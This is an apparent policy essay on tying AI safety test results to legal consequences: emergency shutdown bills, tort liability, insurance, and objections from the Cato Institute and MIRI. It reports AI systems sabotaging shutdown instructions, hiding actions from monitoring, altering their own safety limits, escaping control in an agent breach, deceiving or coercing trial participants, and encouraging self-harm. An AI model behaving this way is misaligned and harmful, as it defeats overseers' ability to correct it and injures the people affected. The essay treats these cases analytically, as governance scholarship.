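The FRONTIER Act requires a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on the scale of its 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds, so the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt, though critics of the thresholds fear that officials could not use the power until a catastrophe had begun. The Act also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists today even if the harm is months away. A developer's lawyers would reply that this reading makes the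 word "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

Proof would be the bigger obstacle. Suppose a government test shows that a model helps novices plan a chemical attack and that its safeguards are easy to get around. The test wouldn't show when an attack would happen or how many people it would harm. To issue a final order, the Secretary would have to connect the result to an attack with more than 50 casualties and explain why the danger is imminent. Officials could probably do this for a severe biological capability with no working safeguards. It would be much harder for a moderate capability, or if the test had a wide margin of error.

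Another limit is that all the harm must arise from a single incident. If criminals used a model for 400 separate break-ins that cost $5 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come near the threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act would set a lower bar for intervention. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it in July, and Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security could intervene after unintended conduct by an AI system had caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also intervene even if no damage had occurred, provided a system had sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hidden its actions from monitoring or changed its own safety restrictions without permission. Officials would have to make the order proportionate to the danger, so they might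 first limit access or computing power. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

But despite its lower bar, the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. On Broadband Breakfast's account, those limits might exclude the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill. The FRONTIER Act does cover internal use, but to act on the breach, the Secretary would have had to show that the agents might go on to cause $1 billion in damage. California's alternative ground, a serious risk of losing control, fits the breach best, if the shutdown power covers unreleased models and OpenAI could not or would not contain its agents.

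The reply to the critics is that a lower threshold invites arbitrary orders. If a law defined "loss of control" as broadly as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does, an official could use a trivial case as a pretext for an order. Developers have reason to worry about this, because the Trump administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February 2026 and in June used an export-control order to force it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Whatever the merits of that order, a company on bad terms with the White House will want a clear threshold and a judge to check the Secretary's orders.

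A high threshold protects such a company less than it seems to. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act bars the government from using other routes only when it acts because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who gave a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival, could argue that the ban did not apply.

The other limits in these proposals do more to prevent abuse. An order that expires in 45 days, rests on evidence the developer can see, and covers only the dangerous function does far less damage if it is wrong. The FRONTIER Act has all three features, but the Secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk even to require one extra safeguard for one group of users, the same finding required for a complete shutdown. Congress could allow short, narrow restrictions after a documented loss of control or a failed safeguard test, and keep the casualty threshold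 for full suspension. Officials could then act on the kind of warning that tests produce, without being able to shut down a company's main product on the same evidence.

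## Make developers pay for harm their tests warned of

Liability leaves the decision to release with the developer, which may have to pay damages if the model injures someone. Nobody has to set a threshold in advance, because the court examines an injury that has already happened. Supporters expect most of the benefit to come long before any trial, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers and to choose the precautions that prevent the most harm for their cost.

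The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main form of AI regulation. He says frontier developers create risks that other people bear, and the textbook remedy is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. A tax can do this for carbon emissions because every tonne does about the same damage. Nobody could calculate a tax on each decision a developer makes, but investigators can often trace an injury to a particular AI system and the company behind it.

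Weil also doubts that regulators could write good rules. They know less about frontier models than developers do, so some rules would be too strict and others too lax. Rules can spread established safety practices, but they give companies little reason to invent new ones. New practices are needed because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

### Harm too large to pay for

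In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1983) names four factors that determine whether liability works better than regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for all the harm, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

For frontier AI, one argument for liability over regulation is that developers know their models best. Liability is probably also cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to examine harmless models too.

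A strong objection to liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $50 million. Liability would not persuade them to spend $200 million on removing the risk, even though the benefit to the public would be five times that amount.

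A developer may also escape payment because nobody can trace the harm to its model. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer may leave no record of the model's answers, and investigators may never find the source of an epidemic. If victims can trace only one injury in five, the developer expects to pay for a fifth of the damage.

Shavell (1984) concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. For AI, that suggests leaving ordinary injuries mainly to the courts and adding regulation where a single failure could bankrupt the company or kill the people who would have sued.

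Weil thinks courts could extend liability even to the catastrophic risks by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, struggles to find volunteers and secretly deceives or coerces people into joining. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

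A developer's own tests for deception would be an obvious source of evidence for the 0.2% estimate. Weil admits that juries would find such estimates hard to make, but replies that a regulator also has to make them, at least implicitly, and before anyone has seen how the system fails.

American law makes such an award unlikely. Courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that these damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Nine times the compensation would be $90 million here, less than a twentieth of the amount Weil calculated. Weil says state courts or legislatures could change the requirement of malice or recklessness.

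The calculation also assumes that dangerous systems usually reveal themselves in small accidents. If only one in four did, a developer would expect to pay $500 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be four times as large to cover the full risk. Weil concedes that liability works badly if such warnings are rare. In a forum discussion, he also agreed that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without much reducing the catastrophic risk. He would therefore allow these punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large one.

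### How a test result enters a case

In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. A developer can argue that it could not have foreseen the danger, but it would struggle to argue this if its own test revealed the danger before release.

Test results also help a court decide what reasonable care required. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, an approach from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would remove a 1% chance of $500 million in damage. The expected damage is $5 million, which is more than the safeguard costs, so a reasonable developer would install it.

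OpenAI is already contesting foreseeability in a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A test showing that the model tends to encourage violent users would counter only part of that argument, because it would not prove that OpenAI knew about this user.

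Under product liability law, a plaintiff can win by proving that the product was defective, without proving that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

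An evaluation can help either side with that comparison. In Bowen and colleagues' chemistry exercise, o1 complied with far fewer dangerous requests than GPT-4o, and a plaintiff could use such a gap to argue that a safer design was available. A plaintiff can also claim that the developer failed to warn users of a danger it knew or could have known about, and an unpublished test result may prove that it knew.

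Product liability may not apply to chatbots, because it covers products and a chatbot may count as a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a chatbot to proceed because they concerned its design, but the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The article also points out that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so it is harder to show which part of the design was at fault.

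Test results matter most when a plaintiff asks for punitive damages, because they can show that a company knew of a danger and went ahead. Ford's crash tests of the Pinto revealed that its fuel system could fail in rear-end collisions at fairly low speeds, and the company sold the car without inexpensive fixes. After a fire in a Pinto killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger, a California jury awarded the boy $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

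Plaintiffs usually get such records through discovery, the stage when each side must hand over relevant documents. The National Law Review predicts that plaintiffs in AI cases will ask for safety evaluations, adversarial testing records and internal messages about release dates. It adds that a developer with a record of thorough testing will be in a much better position than one without.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

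*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known case in which the plaintiffs challenge a developer's testing. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into about a week to launch the model a day before a Google event, and that it tested the model on single prompts although the danger lay in long conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility and has said that Raine broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

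*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, explains that the Raines rely partly on the consumer-expectation test. On that theory, they don't have to prove that the testing was careless, though the allegation that the evaluation was rushed would support their negligence claims and any request for punitive damages.

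On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated Raine's suit with 11 others and stayed all 12 until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026)). Matthew Raine, Adam's father, had opposed coordination. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs alleged in their request for coordination that OpenAI had sold ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". Five of the eight cases in that request concern deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

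Four of the eight also allege that OpenAI broke a criminal law against aiding suicide, and that the breach itself proves negligence. If a statute required a safety test, plaintiffs could make the same argument against a developer that skipped the test, unless the statute ruled this out.

The coordinated cases are moving slowly. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported on 4 August that Judge Ethan Schulman had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. Public reports since then mention no trial date and no ruling on whether OpenAI tested its models properly. A related federal suit, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, survived an early challenge in April, but the judge decided only that it could run alongside a similar state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT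 provoked murder-suicide*.

On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not, and that it rushed from one release to the next with too little testing (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Three lawyers describe the suits as an attack on ChatGPT's design under consumer law (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). A bad test result could be powerful evidence in such a case, because the states could compare it with what the company was telling parents at the time.

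The October complaints also cite OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. If that claim succeeds, a developer could face a penalty for running a dangerous test badly, even if it never released the model.

The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT presented suicide to him in a harmful way. Besides damages, they ask for restrictions on children's access until an independent party verifies that ChatGPT is safe, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If a court granted these restrictions, it would in effect create a release gate for children.

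Social media cases give these plaintiffs some encouragement. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, and on 9 June 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge relied on the difference between design and content, because Section 230, a federal law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Meta expects to win on appeal.

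All of these suits concern harm to individual people or misleading marketing. They don't yet show how a court would handle a case in which a test had warned of a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, where a criminal's decision comes between the release and the harm.

### What strict liability would change

Current American law mostly requires victims to prove negligence, which Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls one of the law's main shortcomings. He would apply strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law already makes people who do such things pay for the resulting injuries, because the danger remains even when they take every reasonable precaution.

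This would go further than strict product liability, which still requires a defect. It would also change the role of test results, which in a negligence case help prove what the developer knew. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't need to prove that, and a developer can't avoid liability by not testing, so the main use of a test is to help the developer estimate how much it is likely to pay. The victim must still prove that the model caused the harm.

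Weil was answering Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. His critics worry that liability could discourage innovation. Suppose a model would bring the public $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer collects $1 billion, and cause $2 billion in expected harm. The public would gain $8 billion overall, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion by releasing the model and so would withhold it.

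Weil's answer is to subsidise useful AI directly and leave developers responsible for the damage their models cause. That would work in principle, but officials would have to estimate the benefits of each kind of model, and Weil doesn't trust them to estimate the risks.

### Europe's new rules and two American bills

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, while American courts have not yet settled whether it is one. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they don't have to prove fault.

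The directive makes test records easier to get. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage.
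- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court will presume it. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. Courts must also take account of any recall or other safety intervention by an authority, so an order to withdraw a model could help victims win damages.

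Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. A company could not use it if its own test had found the problem. A company that skipped a well-known test could not use it either, because the defence depends on what could have been discovered, regardless of what the company knew.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

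A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over fault under national law by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The European Commission saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims still depend on each country's own rules.

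In the United States, one bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability and another would limit it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers in federal court over defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents on how it evaluated the model and where the model fails, and keep them up to date. A developer that acted recklessly would lose the protection. Neither bill has become law.

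### What a passed test should protect against

The RISE Act is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Developers like the certainty, and the protection gives them a reason to test. But if a test misses a danger, the victim bears the loss.

In American law, whether patients can sue the maker of a medical product can depend on the quality of the regulator's review. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the design of a medical device that has passed the FDA's most demanding review. A year later it let a patient sue a drug company over an inadequate warning, even though the FDA had approved the label. No AI evaluation is nearly as rigorous as the review that protects device makers.

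OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law opposes "blanket safe harbors". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls this "a stance rather than a standard", because Congress would still have to decide who can sue, what care the law requires, and whether compliance protects a developer or only counts as evidence of care. For voluntary audits, California chose in SB 813 to treat compliance as evidence of care. The EU directive also gives no general protection to manufacturers that complied with safety rules.

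A safe harbour could reasonably cover only the risk and the version of the model that were tested. Suppose an independent evaluator finds that a model does not help novices make known chemical weapons. If someone later uses that version to make such a weapon, a court might presume that the developer took reasonable care, or rule out punitive damages. The result should offer no protection if the harm was a cyberattack, or if the developer had since connected the model to new tools. A developer that hid a worse result, or ignored a danger that emerged after the test, should lose all protection. The test conditions also matter because, if the Raines' allegations are right, a model could pass on single prompts and still be dangerous in long conversations.

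*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a theoretical scheme with similar limits. It would cap a company's liability as long as its AI agent stayed within certified safety bounds, but the scheme excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm.

Testers may also need legal protection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes safe harbours for researchers and auditors who probe models in good faith, provided that auditors follow established practice and the rule leaves no gap in liability. This would reduce testers' legal risk without excusing developers for the problems found.

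### Insurance as a private gate

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it convinced an insurer that the model was safe enough or raised the money to cover the risk itself. This would make developers pay for risk from the first day of use and restrain overconfident companies that ignore the threat of a lawsuit. His framework still included the idea in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

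An insurer could use evaluation results in setting its prices. It might charge less for a model with strong safeguards than for an equally capable one with weak safeguards, and cut the premium once a repair passed a new test. But an insurance requirement would again have officials setting thresholds, which liability was supposed to avoid, because the law would have to say which capability test determines the amount of cover and how much each result requires.

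Some insurers already work this way on a small scale. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, which assesses AI models, sells cover through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when a model does worse than it did in its initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. These products mostly cover ordinary losses at businesses that use or sell AI tools.

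Other insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide such requests quickly, and to require frontier companies to have explicit AI cover before they win public contracts.

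The amounts of insurance available to frontier developers look small. The Financial Times also reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a sixth of the award in Weil's clinical trial example.

Insurers hesitate partly because AI has little claims history from which to estimate losses. A deeper problem is that many losses could come at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $100 million. Fewer than one year in 500 will bring more than 20 claims, so a reserve of $200 million is almost always enough. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that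 costs every one of them $10 million. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but when the flaw appears the insurer owes $10 billion.

A policy limit protects the insurer from such a bill, but it also removes the insurer's financial reason to pay for tests that bear only on damage beyond the limit. A company that has insured a developer for $1 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

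Governments have taken over part of this risk before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required American nuclear operators to buy insurance and capped their liability, which left the public exposed to any loss above the cap. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested the Act as a possible template for AI. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can write rules that would make every future AI model safe. He therefore argues that developers should bear as much of the catastrophic risk as the law can impose on them.

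## The case against binding consequences

Two groups of critics object to giving test results legal force. The first thinks binding rules would do more harm than good. It includes scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and several people who have shaped the Trump administration's AI policy. The second thinks such rules would be too weak, because developers would treat a passing result as permission to carry on. Its best-known members work on the governance team at MIRI, which wants limits on AI development itself.

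Few opponents of regulation reject every consequence. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, opposes government approval but wants lawsuits to hold developers accountable for harm. David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar" and still an adviser, accepts "targeted" measures. Most of the opponents' arguments are against requiring permission to release a model, and several are much weaker against a narrower rule.

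### What a delay costs

Developers release new models every few months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, according to *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026). Even a much faster agency could leave the public using outdated models. An article in Lawfare argues that such losses compound, because inventors build on earlier inventions.

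Delay could also make people less safe. A model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and the engineers who fix those flaws. Castro points out that much critical software was insecure long before advanced AI, and he would rather repair it than hold models back. If attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, a long review mainly keeps the model from defenders.

The law could address this by allowing defenders to use a model before its general release. Lyons praises Anthropic for doing so with Mythos, which the company judged too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small coalition, including Amazon and Google, so that its members could improve their defences. But such a scheme may not help a small hospital, or a volunteer who maintains widely used software, until the general release.

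The strength of the delay argument depends mostly on how long the review takes. In the invented example used earlier for prior approval, a one-month review was worth the delay if it prevented one catastrophe per 2,000 models. If each month of delay did the same harm, a six-month review would have to prevent one per 333 models, and a five-year review one per 33. The argument is very strong against anything like aircraft certification, but much weaker against a review of a few weeks with a firm deadline. It is weaker still against a remediation duty, which delays only the models that fail.

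### Power over companies out of favour

Castro also argues that technical decisions become political once a company needs the government's permission. He asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if officials could have delayed all its new commercial models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration could extract concessions from a laboratory whose revenue depended on government approval. The first conditions might serve the public, but later ones could restrict speech, as China's conditions already do.

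Londoño argues in the Cato commentary *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that the United States already has something worse than formal licensing. When the administration used export controls against Anthropic in June, it published no standard for what made a model too dangerous. OpenAI then delayed the broad rollout of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, "knows what the requirements are to get licensed".

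This is good evidence that officials will use whatever power they have. But they acted without a licensing law, so the lack of one does not protect anyone. Londoño accepts that under a vetting system created by Congress, even one he dislikes, regulators would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal. He wants Congress to pass a statute that covers only significant risks and puts clear limits on regulators.

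Published reasons, expiry dates and court review would address much of the objection, but they would not remove the pressure on a company to please officials before they make a decision. A judge can cancel an unlawful order, but may never hear about a favour that a company did to avoid one. This pressure is greatest if every release needs approval, and weaker if the government must build a case against a particular model, as it would under the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers.

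### Small companies and open models

Lyons argues that licensing protects market leaders, because they can afford the compliance costs and start-ups can't. He recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. He doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity but notes that companies have often welcomed regulation because it spares them competition. A licence would also push developers to make their products more alike. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warns that even a voluntary review could favour incumbents if it became a release gate in practice.

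Sacks puts it more harshly, describing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" in a quote from Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Amodei has replied that Anthropic tries very hard to write proposals that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

A size threshold deals with most of the cost problem. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it would take 25% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $20 million, but only 1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $500 million. California's penalties apply only to companies above $500 million, so the start-up is exempt.

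Open-weight developers have a better complaint, because they can't filter requests or ban users once other people have the weights. An open model might therefore fail a safeguard test that an equally capable closed model would pass. David Sacks fears that voluntary standards and pre-release tests would become compulsory and disadvantage open models, and he called the idea a "Trojan horse" in August (Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026)).

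Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't solve this, because the burden would still fall more heavily on open models. Supporters can fairly reply that open models also carry more risk, since nobody can recall the weights after release. That risk justifies blocking a model that gives real help with a pathogen, but it is a poor reason to block one whose dangerous abilities anyone can already download. The test should therefore compare an open model with what is already freely available.

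Critics also fear that early rules will outlive their usefulness. Ball told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that we would "lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". The Lawfare article makes a similar point about state AI laws, which tend to stay in force unless they contain an expiry date. Legislators can avoid this by including one, as Hawley and Blumenthal did.

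### Rivals abroad

Sacks says the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose the AI race if it creates an "FDA for AI" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). President Trump gave a similar reason for postponing his executive order in May, according to the South China Morning Post.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish its weights and that Sacks took the result as a warning against approval gates that Beijing would never adopt.

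A contest in building web pages is weak evidence about a model's ability to plan a chemical attack. Sacks also treats a delay in release as a delay in research. A developer that waits 30 days for approval loses sales, but it can keep using the finished model internally and training the next one. Even if it lost the whole month of research, that would be 11% to 17% of the lead Sacks describes.

The harder problem is that a national rule may achieve little. The security expert Bruce Schneier estimates that other frontier models are at most a few months behind the leader and open models less than a year, so a ban can only delay the problem (Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026)). If a foreign open model will have the same dangerous skill in nine months, stopping the American model delays the danger by at most nine months. That delay helps little unless people use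 it to patch software or prepare medical defences. This objection applies to any consequence that reaches only domestic developers, including liability.

### Free speech

Castro compares AI models to publications rather than drugs, and American law has long rejected prior restraint, the requirement of government approval before publication. The Cato Institute argues that AI tools are themselves speech, expressing their developers' views and giving users new ways to express their own. It also fears that "voluntary" standards, compulsory disclosure and aggressive auditors would together push developers to block lawful speech.

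No American law yet requires approval for frontier models in general, so courts have not had to rule on such a requirement. As a partial remedy, Cato itself suggests requiring content-neutral standards that suppress nothing beyond a short list of catastrophic harms. A test of whether a model can break into a network fits that description far better than a test of the political opinions in its output.

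Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has already challenged compelled disclosure in court. In December 2025 it sued over California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes a motion in which the company called this a "content- and viewpoint-based requirement".

The outcome may depend on which of three standards the judges apply, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain:

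- **Strict scrutiny.** The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this.
- **Intermediate scrutiny.** For commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **Zauderer review.** Named after a Supreme Court case, this allows the state to require factual, uncontroversial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive it.

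On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend AB 2013. He applied intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win as the case developed. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A broad ruling in its favour could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that campaigners who support California's law think this unlikely.

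Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because companies had to give opinions about harmful content. By that reasoning, a duty to publish test scores is easier to defend in court than a duty to publish an assessment of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 requires summaries of such assessments. A duty to run a test or repair a safeguard would probably be easier still to defend, because it mainly regulates what a company does. Free speech is therefore a serious objection to some disclosure laws but a weak one to consequences in general.

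### When a pass becomes permission

Lyons warns that a government certificate would give at most "a false sense of security". MIRI's researchers agree, though they want much stricter rules than he does.

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't show that it is absent, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Opponents of binding consequences argue that a release gate ignores this difference if it treats a pass as proof of safety. Customers and officials may then relax other precautions while the developer moves on to a stronger model.

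Researchers outside MIRI share the premise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out the argument that capability tests alone can't justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. Someone must also check whether the results still apply after an update, and whether anyone in the company has the authority to stop a release despite commercial pressure.

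Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues, in comments that the advocacy group Encode reproduces, that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. She says a barrier to release does not address those risks and lengthens the time when only the company can examine the model. Her objection is decisive against a gate that covers only release, but not against rules that also cover internal deployment.

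The false-reassurance argument is compatible with binding consequences when a model fails. Barnett and Thiergart want "conservative red lines" under which development stops if a test reveals a specified capability, until the developer can make a principled case for safety. They expect companies to look for quick, incomplete fixes, or to dismiss a bad result because the science is young, so they want companies to adhere strictly to these lines.

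A law could include the same asymmetry. A bad result would trigger a duty to act, while a good one would bring no safety certificate, no general immunity and no end to monitoring. People might still trust a model too much because it had passed an official test. But developers already advertise their own test results, so that danger already exists and an official test would add to it.

### Limits on development itself

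MIRI's team would prefer to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

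They argue for acting this early because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear. They add that once a dangerous model exists, governments need more intrusive monitoring, because they have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones.

The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and could fall below the monitoring threshold.

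The drawbacks would be severe, and Scher and colleagues admit many of them. The world would forgo useful AI, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, which is close to Sacks's figure. Sacks concludes that America must not slow down, while Scher and colleagues conclude that China must slow down too.

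Computing power is also a cruder measure of danger than a test, and the limit would ban many harmless models. Whether the limit is justified anyway depends mostly on how likely one thinks human extinction is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance unacceptable, and they doubt that developers will learn to control superintelligence in time. On those assumptions, waiting for a bad test result is reckless. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing models has less reason to accept the treaty, since Barnett and Thiergart concede that thorough tests could in principle assess that risk.

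Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages. One writer on MIRI's governance blog, giving a personal view, supports the Hawley–Blumenthal bill as a first step. The writer wants the bill's plan for permanent oversight to also cover how the United States could be sure that other countries weren't building superintelligence. Someone who wants much stricter limits can therefore still support compulsory testing now.

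## Whether test results can support a binding decision

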